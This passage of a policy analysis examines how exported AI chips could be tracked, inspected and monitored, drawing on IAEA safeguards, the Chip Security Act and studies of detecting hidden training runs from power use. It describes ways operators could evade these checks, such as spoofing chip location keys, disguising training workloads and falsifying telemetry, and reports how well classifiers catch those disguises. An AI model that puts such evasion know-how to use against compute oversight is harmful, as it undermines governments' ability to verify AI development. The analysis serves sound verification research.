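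A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the cable may take an indirect route or the network may be busy. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects the method to show only which country a chip is in. That is precise enough to tell the Gulf from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. The method would also struggle to rule out Iran, which is under an American arms embargo and whose coast is only about 250 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. Ruling it out would require a reply to reach an Abu Dhabi server in under two milliseconds, and the chip could spend much of that time signing the number.

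Even a fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key was nearby at that moment. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place. A chip that is broken or on a network without an internet connection cannot reply. If one chip in 1,000 failed to reply on a given day for innocent reasons, a site of 100,000 chips would produce 100 alarms a day, so officials would need a rule for how long a chip may go without replying before somebody has to show it to an inspector.

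Parts of the technology for tracking chips already exist. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of what tracking requires is already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips against theft. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory tracking, says that working prototypes run on H100s. None of this shows whether tracking would work against a government trying to defeat it, which is what matters for an agreement between states.

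### What is known about smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that chip smuggling was a problem. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* quoted him in May 2025 as finding "no evidence" that smugglers were taking the company's AI chips to China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

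The admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. The largest known figure comes from a criminal case in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC. If all the money had gone into AI servers at $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, it would have bought about 40,000 to 60,000 chips, three to five times the 13,000 in the training calculation. The charges are allegations and the chip count is a rough conversion, but a working accounting system would detect losses far smaller than that.

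Congress has focused much of its attention on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought chips from Nvidia. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Investigators have not published an account of where the company's chips went.

Huang blamed chip smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The explanation is self-serving but plausible. Such smuggling depends on intermediaries who buy chips legally, or appear to, and pass them on to buyers who cannot buy them legally. An annual stocktake in Abu Dhabi would not catch a dealer elsewhere whose chips never reached a declared data center. Sales of whole clusters to a few known operators,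 as in the Gulf, are easier to watch than sales through many small dealers. Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries that BIS singled out for license requirements in November.

Some of what senators called evasion would not show up as a discrepancy in chip records. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

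### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025. The original bill would have required chipmakers to include location verification in advanced AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broader and less strict. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for chip diversion, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the act becomes law.

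Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including facility inspections, company statements and location signals that a chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. These mechanisms differ greatly in strength. A company's statement that its chips are in place is like an inventory list that nobody checks. An inspection can verify the statement, and a location signal can cover every connected chip between inspections. The flexibility is useful because audits can cover chips in offline systems that cannot send a signal.

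Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text provides only for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound. An operator who knows the audit date can borrow chips to replace missing ones, which invalidates the sampling calculation. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice audits in its regulations. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the act became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The text also apparently does not cover chips already installed abroad unless they move or change hands.

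#### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that nobody can validate a system worldwide before deploying it worldwide. The group is right, but a trial at a few large sites would show how many false alarms to expect, and a year is enough time to run one.

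Nvidia seems less doubtful than its association. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which supports Foster's account.

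Buyers may worry more about what else the mechanism could do. A host that pays billions of dollars for a cluster would not want Washington to be able to switch it off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that the early draft left out consumer hardware and did not require a kill switch. The draft postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a chip to have a verified license before it could connect. That rule would prevent some misuse instead of only detecting it, but hosts would probably resist it much more than a location check.

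Nvidia now offers its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers can use the software to monitor their chips, and it can indicate which country a chip is in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the software for "neocloud" customers (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The US government could use the software's records in audits. A smuggler would not install it, but if Nvidia knows which chips it sold to a customer, it can ask about any that never appear in the records. Nvidia would, however, be checking its own sales, and it would earn less if it found problems. Nuclear suppliers leave the checking to the IAEA partly to avoid this conflict of interest.

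#### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of December 5, 2026. In July, members of Congress moved to add it and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Scott first signaled support for the bills on December 3, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach all three, and that Congress could release the defense bill within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

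The act would matter most in the UAE. The committee's text appears to apply to covered chips exported to any foreign country, whether or not the exporter needs a license. If that wording becomes law, even approved Emirati companies would have to accept checks on where their chips are.

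## Who would inspect a data center, and what could they check on site?

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could use facility inspections as one way to check for chip diversion. Host governments would want to know in advance who could enter, how much notice inspectors would give and what they could see. The IAEA has settled these points with most of the world's governments, although it had to rewrite its rules after missing a secret weapons program in Iraq.

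### How IAEA inspectors work

Most IAEA visits are routine inspections, in which inspectors check a plant's accounts, test its instruments, and examine seals and camera recordings. Under the standard agreement with NPT members, the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice to plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, and a week's notice to others. It can also make some visits without notice. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed points in a plant.

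The number of nuclear inspections depends on how useful the material would be for a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints rules from the 1960s that still apply in a few countries outside the NPT. Under these rules, inspectors measure material in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while the weight of enriched uranium is multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 5 percent counts as 2.5 effective kilograms and a tonne at 20 percent counts as 40. A reactor with 2.5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year, and one with 40 gets up to eight. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times. A compute agreement could scale visits by total processing performance in the same way, with none for small sites and access at any time for the largest clusters.

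The IAEA can request a special inspection if routine visits and the government's explanations leave a serious question unanswered. It rarely does, because the request amounts to an accusation. North Korea refused one in 1993.

A host government can also reject any inspector the IAEA proposes. If repeated objections obstruct the work, the IAEA's board can take up the matter. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced inspectors. It had a formal right to do so, but the decision left the IAEA with less expertise there. An agreement on data centers could keep the right to object but require the host to accept a replacement within a few days.

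The IAEA uses cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. In 2023 it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, and its inspectors checked 26,000 seals. Many devices now send their data to the agency's offices, so inspectors make fewer trips. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists the UAE's reactors among the places where the agency has approved routine remote transmission. At least one country that hosts American chips, the UAE, therefore already accepts foreign monitoring equipment at a sensitive site.

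Remote equipment matters most when inspectors cannot travel. It helped the IAEA keep track of material in Ukraine during the war. In Iran, the IAEA stopped all field work in February 2026 because of the fighting, and by June it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA 2026). Inspectors of Gulf data centers could face similar interruptions, since a drone damaged an electrical installation at the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant in May 2026.

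The IAEA's inspectorate is small for the work it does. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023 its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days per verification. About 275 of its roughly 870 safeguards staff are inspectors who travel regularly, according to an undated IAEA publication citing 2021 figures. *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, from heise online, gives a higher number of inspectors in its headline.

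The IAEA plans to spend €171.4 million on nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 percent of its operating budget, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states kept the total budget at its 2025 level, although the workload is growing. Some also pay late. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the EU expressed concern that €124.2 million in 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total due, was still outstanding.

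### What Iraq hid

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections at its Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that IAEA inspectors had passed on their way to the declared reactors. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings on a routine visit because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

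Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, in Iraq and elsewhere, although each of these weapons programs was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq's program came closest, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

Under the model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, a government declares much more, including every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places outside their routine visits. They must usually give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours if they are already at the site. They made 183 such visits in 2018, about 6 percent of all field verifications that year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities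 in 2018*. Through complementary access that began in 2019, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran.

Baker found no known major failure where the protocol applies, but a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. The IAEA is cautious about concluding that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. It has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have a protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

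The protocol lets a host protect its secrets through "managed access". Staff may cover equipment, switch off screens and put away papers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host must still give inspectors enough access to answer the question they came to investigate.

### What inspectors could check at a data center

Inspectors would need floor plans, diagrams of the power and cooling systems, and a list of chips before they arrived. The IAEA checks a new reactor against its design before startup, because some parts are hard to reach later. The best time to check a data center is before the operator installs the servers. Builders could also leave places for cameras and separate electricity meters, a practice the IAEA calls "safeguards by design". Much of the Abu Dhabi campus is still unbuilt, so this would be cheap to do there.

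Inspectors could count the chips and randomly check their serial numbers and internal keys. This would confirm that the listed chips were present that day, but it would not reveal who had been using them.

A dishonest host might tamper with a chip instead of moving it, for example by extracting its identity key to defeat location checks. Inspectors could compare the circuit board with reference photographs and confirm that the chip runs software digitally signed by its maker. They could also send a few chips to a laboratory, as the IAEA does with uranium samples.

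Laboratory staff could find changes that nobody could see on site, but they might have to destroy a chip worth $40,000 or more. A random sample of ten chips would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one altered chip if a tenth of all chips were altered, but only about a 10 percent chance if 1 percent were. Laboratory tests would therefore be useful mainly against widespread tampering.

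**Power.** An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts at full load, so 100,000 declared H100s would draw about 140 megawatts. If the meters showed 180 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the extra 40, which could supply more than 28,000 undeclared H100s. A low reading is weaker evidence, because idle chips use less electricity.

Power readings are too imprecise to reveal small losses. If 1,000 chips disappeared, demand would fall by about 1 percent, and a cool day could have the same effect. Inspectors would also have to install or test the meters themselves and look for generators, because a host government may own the electricity company.

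Iraq's undeclared nuclear work gives inspectors of a large campus good reason to look beyond the declared data halls. They could measure the buildings with a laser scanner, compare the results with the plans, and follow the power cables and cooling pipes, which any large cluster needs, to where they end. These checks would establish whether the buildings they searched held a second cluster. Inspectors would need the right to enter any building on the campus at two hours' notice, as the IAEA has at nuclear sites under the Additional Protocol.

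**Movements between visits.** Seals would be of little use on server racks, which technicians open too often, but they would suit electricity meters and stores of spare chips. Servers leave the building through only a few doors, which inspectors could monitor. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recalls that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Cameras could do much of this work at a data center's loading docks, where officials could match each outgoing crate with a declared shipment. An employee could still carry a single GPU out in a bag, but removing a militarily useful number would take hundreds of such trips.

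#### Protecting tenants' secrets

Managed access should be easier at a data center than at many nuclear plants, because an inspector can read a serial number without seeing a tenant's data or model. The operator could cover the names on racks, escort inspectors and forbid phones.

The inspectors' equipment is a harder problem because the host may fear that it contains spyware, and the inspectors may fear that a device supplied by the host gives false readings. The two sides could buy several identical devices together. The inspectors would choose one at random to use, and the host could take another apart.

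Baker notes that governments have accepted greater intrusions. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But finding out what the chips compute would require other methods and could expose much more.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

A host could pass every inspection at its declared sites while running an undeclared cluster elsewhere. Small clusters would be much easier to hide than large ones because they draw less power.

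| Undeclared H100s | Why this number matters | Power at full load | American homes with the same average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | The November 2026 threshold for renting to Chinese customers | 1 MW | 900 |
| 32,000 | Enough for 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days | 45 MW | 37,000 |
| 100,000 | Enough for 10²⁶ calculations in a month | 140 MW | 115,000 |

Satellite images can show a large building with rows of cooling units and a new substation. The IAEA already buys satellite images to look for nuclear sites and acquired 1,768 in 2023. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests research into whether thermal images could reveal how much energy a data center uses. An image can show that a building is probably a data center and roughly how large it is, but not whose chips are inside. A one-megawatt cluster could fit in an ordinary office building,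 where an analyst would have no reason to notice it.

Electricity records could reveal a medium-sized site if the host shared them. A new customer using 45 megawatts day and night would stand out, unless the cluster was next to something much larger. Some aluminum smelters in the Gulf draw more than a gigawatt, and an extra 45 megawatts there could look like a normal change in production.

Inspectors would also have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors do. Work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, as happened in Iran. If a host removed a cluster before an inspection, inspectors might find only empty racks and cooling pipes, which would not prove that advanced chips had been there.

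Procurement records are more promising because they work for sites of any size. If Nvidia has sold more chips to buyers in a country than the declared sites hold, somebody has to account for the missing chips, even if nobody knows where they are. Orders for high-speed network switches could be another clue. But these records would miss chips smuggled in from other countries, and Chinese chips if their makers did not cooperate.

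Such evidence can identify a suspicious building, but inspectors still need the right to enter it. The public text of the Saudi nuclear agreement apparently gives inspectors no right to enter buildings outside the covered sites, and a compute agreement modeled on it would have the same gap.

Governments may also be reluctant to use the right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. In the Gulf, the United States is both protector and chip supplier. A US administration that wanted Emirati help against Iran might prefer not to accuse the UAE of hiding chips. To avoid this problem, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers. For example, an agreement could require a visit within a week whenever a site had an unexplained load above 20 megawatts, so no official would have to allege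 a violation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control agreements and found ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar surveillance and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A host could make the same promises about its data centers.

### Which IAEA tools could carry over?

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec assessed how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want to adopt it and how soon they could, and discussed three tools in detail.

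The IAEA's open-source database gets a high rating. Twice a day, it collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company, and Krawec suggests including shipping information on computer hardware.

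Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some governments send the IAEA more trade data than required, or send it more often. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe their models' abilities and risks, and could add summaries of the computing power they use. They might do this to avoid stricter laws, but they could stop at any time.

Under a hardware inventory scheme, operators would submit a confidential list of the chips, servers, storage and network equipment at each data center. Krawec gives the idea a low rating, considering it sound but unlikely to work soon because it would need a central authority with the power to demand the lists.

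These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. A public database might help researchers notice a new building, but a host that wanted to hide chips would not disclose them. An inventory would be far more useful to a supplier because it gives inspectors something specific to check.

The low rating also depends on Krawec's assumption that the authority would be international. In a bilateral deal, the supplier can demand inventories as a condition of sale. BIS required regular reports from approved foreign data centers under its 2024 program, and the approvals for G42 and Humain also required reporting. The rating should therefore be high for American chips in Saudi Arabia or Qatar. It should be lower for the UAE, where approved companies no longer need licenses, unless Congress passes the Chip Security Act or the administration restores the license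 requirement.

A bilateral inventory would have weaknesses that a world agency could avoid. The United States would have little basis to demand a list of Chinese chips. Hosts might also worry that officials would pass commercial information to American competitors. Krawec suggests that developers would be more willing to take part if the lists stayed confidential, so a bilateral deal would need strict limits on who could read them.

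### What inspections might cost

In 2023, Baker estimated that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate included the inspectors' budget and interruptions at the sites. It covered only large-scale AI development and assumed that engineers would first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips.

Clusters have grown enormously since then, but with random sampling, their size adds little to the cost of inspection. The number of sites affects the cost more, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit than Baker assumed if an agreement covered every cluster above 760 H100s.

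Based on IAEA figures, inspecting a country with ten large sites would cost the host or supplier roughly €10 million a year. This assumes that four inspectors spend five days at each site four times a year, for a total of 800 inspector-days. Each day would cost about €12,000, including laboratories, equipment and office staff, which is the IAEA's verification budget for 2026 divided by its field days in 2023. Qatar's 300,000 chips would cost at least $12 billion at $40,000 each, so a year of inspections would cost about a tenth of 1 percent as much as the chips.

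Interrupting a data center's work for an inspection could cost more than the inspectors themselves. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day would cost the operator $4.8 million. Inspectors should therefore check the chips' identities while they are running and open servers only during planned maintenance.

### Who should send the inspectors?

The United States at first inspected the nuclear equipment it sold, under agreements from the 1950s that let American officials visit reactors and examine records. But customers disliked having inspectors from a foreign government, and a country that bought from several suppliers would have had to admit inspectors from each.

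Starting with Japan in 1963, the United States signed three-way agreements with its customers and the IAEA that made the agency responsible for inspections. The United States suspended its own inspections for as long as the agency's continued. The IAEA's statute lets the agency apply safeguards when the parties to a bilateral arrangement request them. No such agency exists for chips, so the supplier would again have to start without one.

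#### BIS officers

BIS already checks how foreign buyers use American goods and can refuse the next license if it finds a problem. But in 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, each covering several countries and all kinds of controlled goods. At the IAEA's average of about 52 field days per inspector, the ten-site example would need about 15 inspectors, more than the total number of those officers. Congress could pay for more officers, and BIS could send specialists from Washington.

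Hosts would have reason to suspect American inspectors of spying, since US officials acknowledged in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover with UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. The Commerce Department would also have a conflict of interest, because it promotes the chip sales that its inspectors would be checking. Even so, the UAE has accepted American inspectors in principle before, in a nuclear agreement that provides for them if IAEA safeguards stop.

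#### Private auditors

Audit firms already certify data centers' security for customers, so operators are used to them. These firms could start inspecting sooner than a new public agency and could pay market salaries, which could be important for recruitment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The gap matters less for the checks described here, which mostly need electricians and hardware technicians.

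An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems. The supplier could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the firm, collecting the fee from the operator and requiring the auditor to report to both governments. Private auditors would be suitable for counting chips at declared sites but much less suitable for entering a suspected secret site, where they would need a government's backing.

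#### A regional body

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, check civil nuclear material in member states alongside the IAEA. The two inspectorates share some equipment and have developed software together. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint inspection system since 1991.

Hosts might accept a Gulf inspectorate more easily than American officials. But Brazil and Argentina each had a strong interest in knowing whether the other was building a bomb, while Saudi Arabia would have less reason to care whether a Chinese company was using chips in Abu Dhabi. Gulf governments compete for American chips, so one might want to expose another's violations, but they could also agree to be lenient with one another. The United States would probably insist on having its own staff on the teams.

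#### A new world agency

Belfield's proposal for certifying countries' AI regulations would need an international agency, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how such an agency could carry out inspections. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors to the largest sites and wherever the data looked wrong. They would create a new organization instead of giving the work to the IAEA. It would resemble the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, which has long experience of inspecting private companies.

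Their survey of treaties helps explain when such an agency becomes useful. Governments inspected each other in 95 percent of the bilateral cases. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. With a neutral institution, dozens of governments don't have to inspect one another, and a host cannot so easily dismiss the findings as political. The figures show which system governments chose, but not which caught more violations.

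The pattern favors American inspectors for a first agreement with one host. Belfield expects a world agency to take years or decades to build, and the IAEA's unpaid contributions suggest that such an agency might also be short of money. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States could begin by sending its own specialists to suspected sites and using private auditors for routine counts. It could also promise in the agreement to hand over the work to an international agency if one were created, much as it did with Japan's reactors in 1963.

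## How could a verifier tell what the chips are used for?

An inspector can measure how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235, which narrows down what the material could be used for. Sixty percent, for example, is far too high for ordinary reactor fuel. No similar measurement exists for a chip, which looks the same whether it is training a model or answering a bank's customers. Counting chips and metering a site's power can show that the declared machines are present, but not whether tenants are following the agreed limits on use.

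The information a verifier needs depends on what the host has promised. To enforce a limit on large training runs, the verifier must tell training from inference and add up the computation. If only approved models may run, it must know which model is on the chips. A ban on certain customers raises a separate problem, which is checking who the tenants are. A ban on weapons design is the most intrusive to enforce, because someone has to examine what a tenant is working on.

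*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, says a verifier must confirm both that the declared uses are true and that there are no undeclared ones. An operator's log could be accurate in every line and still omit a secret job.

### What the operator's records show

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one used, for how long, how the chips were linked and how much power they drew. If the records show that a job kept 20,000 linked chips busy for two months, it was probably training a model. The records contain none of the customer's data or code, so sharing them reveals little about the customer's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are, and counts these records among the few that governments could use today.

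Operators write these records themselves and could falsify them. An American cloud company that did so could face prosecution at home, but a company owned by the host government has less to fear from American courts. Each company's records also cover only its own machines, so a customer who divides a job among several providers looks like a small user to each. The other methods check the operator's records against evidence that is harder to falsify.

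### Recognizing training from its use of power

During training, all the chips in a run calculate at the same time, exchange their results, and start again. Their power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the servers keep regrouping them. A classifier, which is a program trained on labeled examples, can learn to tell the two apart.

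Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several experiments have since measured them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of GPU, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on disguises left out of its training data. It caught most of them, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training, so a site running 1,000 such jobs a day would have to explain about 30 false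 alarms daily.

These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. They detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, but an added check for the moment when training updates the model raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

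A classifier may still miss a disguise that nobody has anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current a chip draws during each kind of declared work, then raises an alarm when the current matches none of the recordings. On one H200 running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of testing, with a median delay of three seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if an operator corrupts the original recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any sign of failure.

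One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but a cluster of 100,000 would produce more than 11,000 an hour at that rate. Since a large training run needs many chips at once, a verifier could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together. That would reduce false alarms but might miss smaller jobs.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be simpler than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the rhythm of training even when its pace drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least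 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model, which makes cheating more expensive and the hidden run harder to leave out of the accounts. But these results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

All these methods protect trade secrets well because a power reading contains no text, code or weights, but for the same reason they reveal little about what the computing is for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that meters and network monitors added to existing hardware cannot confirm what is being computed. An American official could use a classifier to learn that a tenant in Riyadh was training a model, but not whether the model was meant to read X-rays or find flaws in software.

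### Limiting the links between chips

A supplier could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognize them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer requests send out little more than text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing a data center's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything outside.

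If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and each token takes up four bytes, the whole group sends out about one megabyte a second. To train a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers alongside other groups in the usual way, the group would have to send about 200 gigabytes after every step. At one megabyte a second, that would take more than two days, while a step normally takes seconds. A group working alone for 90 days could do about 10²⁴ operations, 1 percent of the threshold in the diffusion rule.

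Inspectors would only need to check cables and network equipment, so they would learn nothing about the tenants' work. Scher and Thiergart think such limits on communication could be set up with minor changes to existing technology. Ansari, however, rates limits built into chips as speculative, partly because developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

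The limits would suit only a host that had given up large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed at stopping such runs, includes these limits among its possible measures. It would also require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not adequately verify.

### Signed reports from the chip

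Recent AI chips can produce a signed report about the software they are running, a process called attestation. When a chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It can then calculate a hash of the program it loads and sign the hash with its internal key. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but does not reveal the program's contents. A verifier who has the hash of an approved program can confirm, without access to the tenant's data, that the chip loaded that program.

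With suitable software, such reports could show how much computation a job used or whether a developer ran a required safety test. They rely on confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered since the H100. Leading training runs use many thousands of GPUs, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that existing versions of confidential computing did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would.

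Chips also have counters that record how many operations they perform. Manufacturers designed these counters to help engineers find faults, so they are not secure against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. One proposed design would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100, so space on the chip is a minor problem. Most of the delay comes from designing and manufacturing new chips and waiting for them to replace old ones.

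The United States has some reason to trust a chip that an American company designed, but the host would control the building where the chip is kept. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around similar protections on ordinary processors, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing could withstand every government. The host may worry that the chip reports more to Washington than the agreement allows, and inspection can't easily settle that fear. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that checking the entire structure of a finished advanced chip would destroy it.

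### Repeating a sample of the declared work

A verifier can get the strongest evidence about a declared job by repeating part of it. During a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the training code and a record of the data used between copies. The operator gives the verifier a hash of each file, so that the verifier can detect any later substitution. The verifier selects a few intervals at random. For each one, a trusted computer starts from the saved copy, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the next copy. For inference, the computer reruns a sample of past requests on the declared model and compares the new answers with the original ones. Unlike power readings, this can show which model produced the original answers.

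As with counting chips, a small random sample is enough to find widespread lying. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 records at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Repeating 0.1 percent of the work done by 100,000 chips would take only about 100 chips.

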